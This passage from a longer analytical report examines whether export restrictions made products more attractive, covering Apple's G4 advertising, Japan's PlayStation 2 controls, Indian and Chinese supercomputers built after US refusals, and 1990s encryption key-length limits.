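| March 2000 | 354,000 | 27,200 | Restriction eased in January; original speeds back in February |
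| June 2000 | 351,000 | 27,000 | Higher limits in force |

The 59% jump in sales between the September and December quarters of 1999 mostly reflects supply rather than the success of the tank advertisement, because Motorola could not make enough G4 chips. Computerworld New Zealand's *Apple beats Q4 estimates, signs IBM to make G4 chips* reported that, according to Apple's finance chief, Fred Anderson, the company had taken over 150,000 orders for the G4 by the end of September and shipped only 64,000. At least 86,000 orders therefore carried over into the next quarter. If Apple had filled them in September and nobody had cancelled, sales would have been about 309,000 in the first quarter and 269,000 in the second, a fall of 13%. The September figure was also low because rumours of new models had led some customers to wait, according to TidBITS's *Apple Posts $111 Million Profit*.

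Comparing the December 1999 quarter with the one a year earlier avoids the depressed starting point. Power Mac sales rose by 9%, but the later quarter was a week longer, and average weekly sales rose by only about 1%. Power Macs accounted for only 29,000 of the 433,000 additional computers Apple sold. Apple (2000) credited the growth to two consumer machines, the iMac and the iBook.

A modest effect could still be hidden in these numbers. In October, Apple responded to the shortage by cutting the speed of each G4 model by 50 MHz while keeping the prices, so $1,599 now bought 350 MHz instead of 400. The cut must have put off some buyers, while the label may have attracted others. The slowest model would still have rated about 2,160 MTOPS, so Apple's advertising claim still held. The end of the restriction doesn't settle the matter either. The weekly sales rate rose by 7% in the March 2000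 quarter, when any appeal the label had should have ended. But Apple restored the original speeds in February at unchanged prices (Apple, 2000), and sales were still 12% lower than a year before.

The early orders are the best evidence that the label helped sales, since 150,000 in under four weeks is a lot for a professional computer. But Apple also took orders for more than 250,000 new iMacs in the first week after announcing them, and for over 300,000 iBooks between late July and mid-October, without advertising either as a restricted weapon. These were cheaper machines for a different market, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a new Apple product could sell out in 1999 without a danger label.

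Analysts at the time expected little from the advertisement. In Plotkin's *Apple's New TV Campaign Targets Intel*, the consultant Tim Bajarin doubted that it would "move anyone off the Intel platform", though he thought the G4 would appeal to Apple's existing desktop publishers and graphics professionals. These customers had little to learn from an export rule because they knew Apple well and could time the machine on their own Photoshop files. That was a better test than a theoretical rating or Jobs's demonstration on stage. Martin Reynolds of the research firm Dataquest complained that the G4 in that demonstration had a Photoshop plug-in that the Intel PC lacked.

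Apple's regional figures offer weak evidence that lost access reduced sales. In the December 1999 quarter, Apple sold 6% fewer Macs of all kinds in Asia-Pacific outside Japan than a year earlier, while sales in the Americas rose by 35%. The region included China but also Australia, where no restriction applied, and the decline was 3,000 machines.

### Japan's permit for the PlayStation 2

Sony put the PlayStation 2 on sale in Japan on 4 March 2000. In mid-April, Japanese newspapers revealed that the trade ministry had placed export controls on the console. Chang (2000), in *Sony*, reported for Reuters that the console and its memory card were officially designated "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". The ministry was concerned that components could be useful in devices such as missile guidance systems, which also have to process images quickly. Hong (2000), in *Loosened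 Controls*, adds that the first restriction, in early March, concerned the console's encryption, and that the weapons-related one came in April. A ministry official told Reuters that the controls dated from March.

In practice, the designation required a permit for exports worth more than 50,000 yen. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad but needed permission for two. Breaking the rule could mean up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Sony described the controls as little more than paperwork and already had permission to export to the United States and Europe. It did not try to avoid the controls; an official at its games subsidiary said the company could not compromise the console's technology just to escape them. Within days of the newspaper reports,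 the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, simplified the procedures. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product", he said, as quoted in Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000).

The sales figures cannot show whether the designation increased demand. Sony shipped 1.4 million consoles in the first month, before the public had heard of the designation. When the console reached the United States later that year, shops ran out, and sales then depended on how many Sony could make. Any extra demand from the designation would have lengthened the queue without increasing sales. An analyst quoted by Reuters expected that the designation would not reduce sales either, because demand was already so strong.

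### The reports that Iraq was buying consoles

That December, Farah (2000) wrote in *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's*, an article for the website WorldNetDaily, that as many as 4,000 consoles were on their way from American shops to Iraq, according to a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report. Unnamed intelligence sources told him that Iraq could link the consoles into a crude supercomputer for calculating missile trajectories or designing nuclear weapons, and that 12 to 15 of them might control a pilotless aircraft. If true, the story would have been a remarkable case of a dangerous buyer seeking out a designated product.

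The evidence was poor, because Farah quoted anonymous officials and the intelligence report itself never appeared. *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000) describes how NBC and other outlets then carried a similar claim from an unidentified customs officer, who said that consoles were disappearing from toy shops around Detroit. The officer may have been a second source, or may have been repeating the first. Sony's spokeswoman called the story "completely unsubstantiated" and pointed out that hardly anyone could find a large number of PlayStation 2s that Christmas. Sony had an interest in denying the story, but the console was in fact in short supply.

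Experts also doubted that the plan made sense. A Commerce Department official told Krebs that desktop PCs rated at up to 6,500 MTOPS were easier to get than the console, which was scarce that season. In *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000), a games specialist said that the console as sold could not link its processors with those of other consoles. Out-Law, a legal news site, cited a British source close to the intelligence services, anonymous like Farah's informants, who said that Iraq had no shortage of PCs. The FBI and US Customs were reportedly looking into the claim, but none of these accounts mentions a seizure or prosecution. Legends Revealed's *Did Iraq Really Use Playstation 2 to Help Develop Their Weapon Systems?* (2012) later rated the story false, largely because of the same objections. "Unproven and unlikely" would be fairer, since nobody showed where the 4,000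 consoles were supposed to have gone.

Even if the story were true, it would not be an example of the signal effect. Farah did not mention the Japanese designation. His explanation was that United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from buying computers but did not cover games consoles, which customs inspectors treated as toys. Iraq would then have wanted the PlayStation 2 as a substitute for the computers it could not get, which is the denial effect, and partly because inspectors did not regard it as dangerous. Later coverage added the designation as supporting detail. Out-Law reported that Japan had classified the console as "a military weapon", the same mistake as in Apple's advertisement.

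### Why Apple advertised its restriction and Sony did not

Apple's advertisement is good evidence that a seller can use a restriction in its marketing. David Moody, a marketing director at Apple, told Asiaweek, "Boy, have we had fun with it". Apple evidently believed that customers would see the government's caution as a sign of the machine's power. Its sales figures do not show that many customers bought one for that reason. If some did, nobody could separate the rule's effect from that of an expensive, funny commercial, which might have worked as well with a different joke about speed.

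The two companies also had different things to gain. Apple had under 5% of the desktop market by value and was trying to convince professionals that its chip was faster than Intel's. Sony already had more buyers than consoles, and it needed the ministry's goodwill to export the six million it planned to sell in Europe and the United States. Apple could joke about the rule because it barely affected the company's business. Asia-Pacific outside Japan brought in about 3% of Apple's revenue that quarter, going by its *Q1'01 Summary Data*. Asiaweek's writer in Hong Kong, who could not buy the computer, found it "harder to chuckle" at the advertisement.

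## Supercomputers India and China built after being refused American ones

In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer from Cray Research of Minnesota, to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that Indian officials expected it to produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, a job that took less powerful machines more than 150. The US government worried that India would use the computer to design nuclear weapons, or that the Soviet Union would obtain the technology. India got a smaller Cray and developed at least five designs of its own. Three decades later, the United States refused China the Intel processors it wanted for the world's fastest computer, and within two years China had built a faster one with Chinese chips.

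### What Washington refused India

The negotiations took more than a year. ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure*, which draws on newspapers of the time, describes long arguments over safeguards and inspections. At one point India looked into buying a Japanese supercomputer instead, which suggests that it cared more about performance than about having an American machine. In March 1987 President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the draft safeguards were a satisfactory basis for a sale (National Security Archive, 1987). That October the two governments cleared the way for India to buy the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million. Until then only Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company had been able to buy that model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

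Indian critics called the Cray X-MP/14 second-rate technology. In a 1987 answer to the upper house of parliament, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, a minister conceded that Washington considered the larger X-MP/24 "not releasable" for the time being, but said that the smaller model met India's needs and used identical processors. It had one processor instead of the two in the machine India had asked for. American officials monitored its use on site until 1994.

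Washington was stricter with India's second request. Stuart Auerbach (1993), in a newspaper report reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), described a $10 million Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to stop the institute from using it for weapons, and India gave up in December 1992. Three months later the computer was still on the factory floor, where Cray used it to test spare parts. Despite two years of official alarm, it did not attract another buyer, because most institutions wanted something newer.

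### Why Indian laboratories started building

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), founded in August 1988, had three years to deliver a computer that could perform a billion floating-point operations per second, or one gigaflop. In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, L. M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Bangalore institute, attributes the project to delays in getting the Cray and to "a firm belief" that India had the talent to develop its own technology. The first reason is the denial effect, and the second is confidence or pride. C-DAC's founding director, Vijay Bhatkar, put more weight on wounded pride. He told CrazyEngineers that the United States had agreed to sell, but on "humiliating conditions", and that Gandhi then called on Indian scientists to build a supercomputer themselves.

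The clearest account of a refusal comes from a defence laboratory. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, recalls visiting the defence minister's scientific adviser in March 1987. The adviser needed a supercomputer to design a fighter, the Light Combat Aircraft, and told him, "As you know the CRAY is not available to us." Reagan's letter agreeing to sell India a Cray reached Gandhi the same month, but that machine was for weather forecasting. Auerbach cites a 1992 *Times of India* report that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use it for work on the fighter and on missiles. The defence project, PACE, therefore came from a refusal that was never lifted. Patnaik's survey shows that other laboratories had their own reasons for building supercomputers.

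| Machine | Builder | Work began | Speed on real programs or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flosolver | National Aerospace Laboratories | 1986 | Over 15 megaflops (later model) |
| CHIPPS | Telecommunications research centre | February 1988 | Target of 200 megaflops |
| PARAM 8000 | C-DAC | August 1988 | 100 to 200 megaflops |
| PACE | Defence laboratory in Hyderabad | August 1988 | Over 30 megaflops |
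| ANUPAM | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre | 1991–92 | 52 megaflops (eight processors) |

Flosolver, an Indian parallel computer, was running in 1986, while the Cray talks were still going on. Its builders needed more computing power than their ageing mainframe could provide, and were following similar projects abroad. They had seen, as Venkataraman did a year later, that many cheap microprocessors working in parallel could do some of the work of a Cray processor, which India had no hope of copying. Without such microprocessors, India would probably have had nothing to build after the refusal. Since they were available, some Indian laboratory would have built a parallel computer even if Washington had sold India everything it asked for. The refusal more plausibly explains the size of the effort and why the government created a national centre for it.

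None of these participants says that American caution taught them how valuable supercomputers were. India had asked for the Cray before the refusal, so whatever the refusal signalled about the value of supercomputers probably had little effect on India's decision to build its own.

### PARAM against the Cray

C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype at a conference in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, in the summer of 1991. The project took about 300 person-years. Patnaik puts the budget at 375 million rupees, while *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation by a C-DAC director, gives 300 million. Auerbach put it at $10 million and remarked on the coincidence that a Cray cost the same. The amounts match because of the exchange rate. The rupee lost more than half its value against the dollar between 1988 and 1993, and at the 1988 rate the budget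 was worth roughly $21 million to $27 million.

The original PARAM had a theoretical peak of one gigaflop, but only 10 to 20% of that, or 100 to 200 megaflops, was available to applications. Auerbach reported that the 1993 model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore. This was probably a comparison of peak speeds, since Patnaik credits a 16-processor version of that generation with the same 100 to 200 megaflops as the original. Even PARAM's peak speed was low compared with that of newer American machines. A 16-processor PARAM 9000 from the mid-1990s was rated at 0.96 gigaflops, while 16-processor systems from IBM and Silicon Graphics were rated at 4.22 and 5.76 gigaflops respectively.

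The most relevant test was the weather forecast for which India had wanted a Cray. Engineers adapted the weather centre's program to run on PARAM, Flosolver and ANUPAM. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) quotes Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, as saying that it "did not give exact results" and that its performance was unstable. Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Neither man was neutral, since Bhasin had moved to Cray's new owner, Silicon Graphics, and Bhatkar ran C-DAC. But the weather centre was reportedly planning to buy another Cray, as was the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, whose computing chief said ANUPAM would need modifying for the high-speed jobs he had in mind.

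PARAM's real advantage was its price. In 1993 it cost about $350,000, while a basic Cray cost $10 million. Flosolver's makers quoted a price of 5 million rupees, against 200 million for the weather centre's Cray. The India Environment Portal's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* reports that they claimed the two machines were equally powerful, though the four-processor Flosolver they demonstrated took longer to run the forecast.

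By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. In 1993 Auerbach had listed at least five foreign buyers (universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and two Russian institutes), so he may have counted orders that fell through. C-DAC exported few machines by either count, and the two Russian institutes reportedly chose PARAM for its low price.

### What the refusal cost India

Weather forecasting suffered only modestly, because the X-MP/14 arrived in 1988, about three years before PARAM. The aircraft designers waited longer. The defence laboratory finished its 128-processor PACE in 1992, five years after the adviser's complaint, and by then users wanted much greater speed. The laboratory had designed its own arithmetic chip, three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced. But India could not manufacture the chip, the foreign factory was late, and newer processors had overtaken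 the design by the time the samples arrived.

Venkataraman thought software was the greater loss. He wrote that a "computer drought" lasting from the 1970s into the 1980s had left Indian scientists with almost no experience of writing large programs. They bought packages from abroad without the source code and became "competent drivers instead of designers". He named American export policy as only one cause, along with a shortage of foreign currency, pressure to buy from a state-owned computer maker, and decision-makers who knew little about computers. He still considered the parallel projects worthwhile for the people they trained, but complained that nobody had organised a second phase. C-DAC did go on to build larger machines.

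Public accounts became simpler and more patriotic. Kuvelkar's slides describe the United States denying the sale and India then founding C-DAC, but omit the Cray that India bought. *Super-Computers*, a chronology from India's NCBS Archives, is subtitled "Reverse impact of a denial regime". A profile of Bhatkar in Outlook India claimed that PARAM performed as well as a Cray and that Cray was now cutting its prices to win back a country it had spurned. The refusal clearly inspired national pride, which helped C-DAC's reputation, but India's weather forecasters and nuclear scientists still wanted Crays.

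American policy towards India did loosen. By 1996 Cray's new owner was selling there again, and the tier 3 rules of that January allowed Indian civilian buyers much faster machines. The same limits applied to countries that had built nothing like PARAM, so India's machines probably weren't the main reason for the change. American lobbying and faster ordinary chips explain it better. In the 1990s the Commerce Department licensed an American computer for an Indian institute known for missile work, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. India's nuclear tests in 1998 brought new sanctions, but the United States raised the computer limits again in 2002.

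Bhatkar suspected that the Americans had relaxed the embargo to stop an Indian industry from developing. American suppliers soon dominated again. According to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*, C-DAC's own PARAM Padma of 2003 ran on IBM processors. In Kuvelkar's 2019 list of India's fastest computers, the top three are Crays and C-DAC's best is seventh. When the government launched the 45-billion-rupee National Supercomputing Mission in 2015, 27 years after the founding of C-DAC, self-reliance was still a goal.

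### China's cancelled upgrade

China started from a much stronger position. In June 2013 the National University of Defense Technology's Tianhe-2, installed in Guangzhou, became the fastest computer in the world. It ran at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion operations per second, nearly twice the speed of the best American machine. Intel chips supplied most of its computing power, although the network connecting them was Chinese. The university planned to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflops with more Intel chips.

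In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship processors for China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department put the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It said it believed the Tianhe machines were used in nuclear explosive activities.

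The university was barred from buying Intel's accelerators, so it used a Chinese one, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded Tianhe-2A appeared in the world rankings in 2018 at 61.4 petaflops, about three years later than the Intel version had been due. Programmers who had tuned their software for Intel's accelerators also had to adapt it to an unfamiliar chip.

Chinese work on processors began well before the refusal that is usually credited for Sunway TaihuLight. The machine took first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops and used only Chinese processors. Another organisation built it, in Wuxi, at a centre that was not on the 2015 list. It came 22 months after Intel learned that it needed a licence, which is too short a time to design a new 260-core processor, manufacture over 40,000 and get them working as one computer. An earlier Sunway machine had already run on Chinese processors in 2011, at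 about 0.8 petaflops. The Sunway chips go back to about 2006, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had started work on a separate processor, Loongson, in 2001. According to Delhi Defence Review, China had prioritised high-performance computing since 2002.

The refusal can't have started these programmes, though it may have brought them more money or urgency, and it certainly gave the Chinese press a better story in 2016. TaihuLight would probably have taken first place anyway, since the planned Intel upgrade would have had a peak speed only slightly above what TaihuLight actually reached.

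TaihuLight cost about 1.8 billion yuan, or $270 million, including the building, research and software. It was much better at arithmetic than at moving data in and out of memory. The ranking uses Linpack, the equation-solving test, which favors arithmetic power. On a second test that depends more on moving data, TaihuLight managed 0.37 petaflops against 0.58 for the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2. It was still used for serious research, and a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in the field, for an atmospheric simulation they ran on it in 2016. But programs needed a lot of work to run well on it.

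### The ranking as a national trophy

The TOP500 ranking appears twice a year and depends on owners submitting their results. It had made supercomputers a matter of national prestige well before the Intel refusal. When a Chinese machine first topped the list in November 2010, President Obama mentioned it in his next State of the Union address, in a passage about foreign competition. A rival government could therefore learn how good China's computers were without an export order. The Entity List notice gave no new information about their performance, though it did add an allegation about nuclear work.

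China passed the United States in number of systems on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2016. In November 2019, according to Kuvelkar, China had 227 of the 500 systems and the United States had 118. But most of China's systems still depended on American processors. Kuvelkar's figures show that 470 of the 500 systems used Intel processors, so at least 197 of the 227 Chinese systems must have used them.

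Around 2021 China stopped submitting its most powerful new machines to the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. Chinese researchers won that year's Gordon Bell Prize with a calculation that ran at more than an exaflop (a thousand petaflops) on a new Sunway system, which did not appear on the list. An American computer became the first official exascale machine in 2022. The usual explanation is that publicity invited further restrictions, since Washington had added more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List in 2019 and 2021. If so, China gave up a title it could probably have won to protect its supplies, and it would have kept submitting if it had seen being put on the Entity List as free advertising.

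### Whether the controls created the competitors

Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, put the industry's case in 1993: "The United States government essentially created competition for Cray." She asked why an Indian buyer would choose a Cray when it could get a cheaper machine that supported local industry and didn't use up foreign currency. Gary Milhollin, who later defended the computer controls before Congress, disagreed. He said India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy, because a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

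Kjaer's argument is weak on commercial grounds. At the 1993 price, all 30 PARAMs sold by 1996 would have brought in about $10.5 million, roughly the price of the one Cray that was never shipped to Bangalore. The cancelled order probably hurt Cray more than competition from the PARAM did. That fits GAO's findings, which include no lost tier 3 sales. GAO believed that the machines built in India, China and Russia had limited capabilities.

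Her argument is better on security. American officials could watch the weather centre's Cray and keep missile designers away from it, but they had no say over the slower computers that India built itself. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to India's nuclear programme, used one of these, ANUPAM, for more than 50 applications.

One reply is that India and China would have built competing machines anyway, and that controls made those machines later and weaker. This fits India fairly well. Flosolver came before the refusal, and after a decade of effort Indian machines were still well behind American ones. Only the first part of the reply fits China. Its processor programme was already years old by 2015. The refusal delayed one Chinese computer by about three years, but the country's next machine was the fastest in the world for two years.

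## Key-length limits on exported cryptography in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. For much of the 1990s, an American company could easily export general-purpose encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Most stronger products legally counted as munitions. Anyone could compare key lengths, whereas few buyers could have judged a computer's speed from its MTOPS rating, and foreign customers came to see 40 bits as a sign of a poor product. Foreign companies advertised that they could sell software with longer keys than their American competitors could.

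### What each extra bit adds

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. If the encryption method is sound, an attacker has to try keys one by one, so the work grows in the same proportion, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

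Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reports that Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, won a prize that year for finding a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. He used 250 computers that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would take 11 hours, every 56-bit key 82 years, and every 128-bit key about 4 × 10²³ years.

A long key alone does not make a product secure. Goldberg and a colleague also found that they could work out the keys in Netscape's web browser in under a minute, because the program did not choose them randomly enough. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) described a Danish product that used a 56-bit method but built each key from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ possible keys, about 209 billion, a fifth as many as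 a 40-bit key allows. A buyer who went by the advertised method would have thought the product 65,000 times harder to break than American export software, when in practice it could be easier.

### From the munitions list to the open market

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own State Department licence. The department treated encryption as a munition, so it could refuse a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to exempt mass-market programs that used either of two approved methods with 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could then break such a key in about a month. Banks, however, could usually obtain strong American encryption for their own communications.

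The Clinton administration wanted to allow strong encryption as long as somebody held a spare key that police could obtain with a court order. This arrangement was called key escrow and later key recovery. Few adopted the government's first attempt, the Clipper chip of 1993, so officials used the export rules to promote key escrow. When the president gave the Commerce Department control of commercial encryption exports in late 1996, makers could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery within two years. The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 government standard. IBM's original design had used 128 bits, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

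The later steps in the table follow the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | Longest key that was easy to export | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software using an approved method |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | Promise to develop key recovery; no limit for products that already had it |
| May 1997 | No limit | Products designed for financial transactions, after one review |
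| September 1998 | 56 bits | No promise needed; one review; embargoed and terrorist-listed countries excluded |
| January 2000 | No limit | Retail products, after one review; seven countries excluded |

By the time the government dropped its conditions on exporting 56-bit encryption, a machine costing about $250,000 had already broken a 56-bit key. Diffie and Landau attribute the final loosening of the controls partly to the Internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore, and partly to free software written by programmers around the world. Congress also pressed for change, with 258 members of the House of Representatives sponsoring a bill to relax the controls, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). The administration kept its authority over exports by changing the rules before the House could vote.

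### Why 40 bits became a mark of weakness

Netscape's browser came in two versions. The boxed version for the United States and Canada supported 128-bit keys, while the version on the Internet was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Ordinary users could notice this difference, even if the export rule behind it was obscure.

The key-length limit mainly made buyers think less of the products within it. If the US government allowed a product to be exported, a foreign buyer could infer that American intelligence could read anything encrypted with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in 1997 that the government had limited exports to key sizes that the National Security Agency (NSA) could crack.

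The best evidence that buyers responded to labels comes from a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999). The study found that customers could not tell how strong a product's encryption actually was, so they sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that seemed weaker. A foreign product labelled as using DES or another strong algorithm could hurt American sales even if it was less secure than its maker claimed. Both agencies helped run the export controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm to American sales.

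Demand for long keys also went beyond what security required. Diffie and Landau write that users around the world came to feel that keys should be 128 bits long. Experts argued that there was no point in making encryption stronger than the system around it, but this argument had little effect on customers because long keys seemed to cost no more than short ones. Denning thought public perception was perhaps the most important reason for long keys.

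Still, much of what foreign buyers disliked about export software was a real weakness in the product. Its makers had weakened it to comply with the rules, and after Goldberg's demonstration customers could know that 40 bits was too few without inferring it from the government's attitude. The limit made the product worse as well as damaging its reputation, and sales figures alone could not separate these effects.

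### What Americans chose

Americans could legally use encryption of any strength within the United States, so if the export limit had made strong encryption more attractive, they should have sought out the 128-bit browser. But the National Research Council found that the 40-bit download was much more widely used there because it was much easier to get. Many users had probably never heard of key length, which would explain why the signal effect was absent.

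Most people showed little interest in encryption of any kind. Denning cites a count of 648,613 public websites in December 1996, only 10% of which offered SSL, the usual method of encrypting web traffic. A Chamber of Commerce survey estimated that 17% of American companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995.

Manufacturers also limited Americans' choice of encryption. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that they often made only the weaker version of a product. Microsoft, for example, shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second, stronger version of a program for the home market was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it was not. Diffie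 and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home would have shown foreign customers that they were getting second best.

The limit therefore held back strong encryption within the United States, where it did not legally apply. This may have been partly intentional, since Diffie and Landau believe the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. Some of the weak software long outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers force some modern browsers and servers to use export-grade keys.

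### Counting foreign products

In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues, based mainly at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. They updated a database that the American security company Trusted Information Systems had started in 1993. They asked for information in online discussion groups, read buyers' guides and searched the web. Within three weeks they had found 149 products that were not in the December 1997 count. Germany's total rose from 76 to 104 and Japan's from 6 to 18, and six countries appeared for the first time.

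The survey shows that foreign encryption was widely available, but it is much weaker evidence of the limit's effects. Hoffman and colleagues counted products without measuring sales, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with a million. Some of the growth in the count came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a company with five products. They identified strong methods, with keys longer than those of DES, in at least 167 products, or about a fifth of the total. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned for strong encryption, partly funded the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security company.

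They also did not update the American count, so the growth is hard to interpret. Earlier figures from the same database, including those Denning cites for 1996, allow a rough comparison.

| Date | Foreign products | American products | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 570 | 823 | 59% |
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 59% |
| May 1999 | 805 | Not updated | Unknown |
| February 2016 (separate survey) | 546 | 304 | 35% |

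During 1997 the number of foreign encryption products grew by 15% and the number of American ones by 17%. These figures are not evidence that foreign developers were displacing American ones. Demand for encryption was rising everywhere as businesses moved online, and many of the foreign products would probably have appeared without the American export limits.

The 2016 figures come from *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), which drew on suggestions from readers of a popular security blog and searches of Wikipedia, app stores and the software site GitHub. It found very few of the products from the 1999 survey. The American share was lower sixteen years after the limit ended than it had been under the limit. If the rules had been the main thing holding American products back, one would expect the share to have risen. The two surveys looked in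 different places, though, so the comparison is weak.

Schneier and colleagues also write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of existing products cannot establish this, because there might have been more products, or more people using them, if Microsoft and Netscape had been free to ship strong encryption everywhere.

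### Advertising against American encryption

Some foreign companies told customers about the American limit. Hoffman and colleagues reprint a web page on which JCP Computer Services, a British company, called American export versions "crippled". Cybernetica of Estonia promised "long keys and no backdoors". Data Fellows of Finland pointed out that its products did not fall under the American arms-export regulations (ITAR). European manufacturers later promoted "ITAR-free" satellites in much the same way.

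Other vendors exploited the Clinton administration's interest in having users deposit spare keys. Utimaco guaranteed that, because it was a German manufacturer, no national rule required its customers to deposit their keys. An advisory subcommittee of the President's Export Council complained in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The subcommittee called this a misinterpretation, "perhaps deliberately" made, and admitted that some countries would never trust foreign security products anyway. American policy made American products look compromised in this case, rather than powerful.

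Like Apple's tank commercial, these advertisements show what sellers expected to persuade buyers. Hoffman and colleagues searched for examples and did not report how many of the 512 foreign companies they identified advertised this way. Still, the sales pitch seems to have been based on the limit. In 2016 Schneier and colleagues found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, and foreign sellers rarely mentioned possible American backdoors, even though Edward Snowden had exposed NSA surveillance three years earlier.

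The limit also influenced at least one foreign government. In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned the country's Central Vigilance Commission that American export limits made the products too weak to rely on. The commission responded that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy security software from India.

### Why customers bought from foreign companies

Brokat, founded in Germany in 1994, is the clearest case of a company that grew because American firms could not export strong encryption. German banks wanted stronger encryption for Internet banking than Netscape's and Microsoft's export browsers offered, and Brokat supplied it. By 1998, according to the Export Council's subcommittee, it had 250 employees and half the European market. Its customers could not get what they wanted from the obvious suppliers, which explains why they turned to Brokat even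 if the American restriction did not make strong encryption more attractive to them.

Losing access to strong US encryption explains Brokat's start better than its later growth. The United States relaxed its export rules for financial products, including home banking, in May 1997. Two years later, Brokat announced that its quarterly sales had risen by 125% in a year. By then, encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, and the company had used its early lead to sell other kinds of electronic commerce software.

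Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program called WebSecure that upgraded the connection between a 40-bit browser and a web server to 128 bits. It also gave European customers a way around the American limit. But Baltimore also listed IBM, Digital Equipment and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as customers, and all three could buy strong American encryption at home.

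A more practical explanation for the multinationals is that they could not freely send strong American software to every office and business partner abroad, though the label may have attracted some of them. In Computer Business Review, Tunbridge quotes an expert at an American supplier who said global companies wanted a single product for every country. Ari Hypponen of Data Fellows told the same magazine that big corporations that wanted to do secure business globally would "go outside the US". Both men were describing the trouble the rules caused, not a belief that restricted encryption must be good.

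Data Fellows said its sales had doubled every year since its founding in 1988, four years before the 40-bit exception. It also sold antivirus software, so its growth is weak evidence about the effect of encryption rules. Check Point, an Israeli company, earned 45% of its revenue in the United States in early 1999, but those sales are also weak evidence because its main product was a firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a network.

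Thawte, a South African company, sold certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It had also offered a web server with full-strength encryption, which American competitors could not freely supply abroad. In December 1999 the American certificate company VeriSign agreed to buy Thawte for about $575 million in shares. By then the US government had announced that the key-length limit would end, so VeriSign was probably paying for Thawte's customers and market share rather than its freedom from American rules.

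In 1997 the American company Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it held a stake, so that foreign customers could get strong encryption without an American export. The plan stalled when the US government looked into whether Sun had helped the Russians. The software was based on a protocol that Sun had designed, so the Russian version appealed to Sun because the company hoped to be able to ship it.

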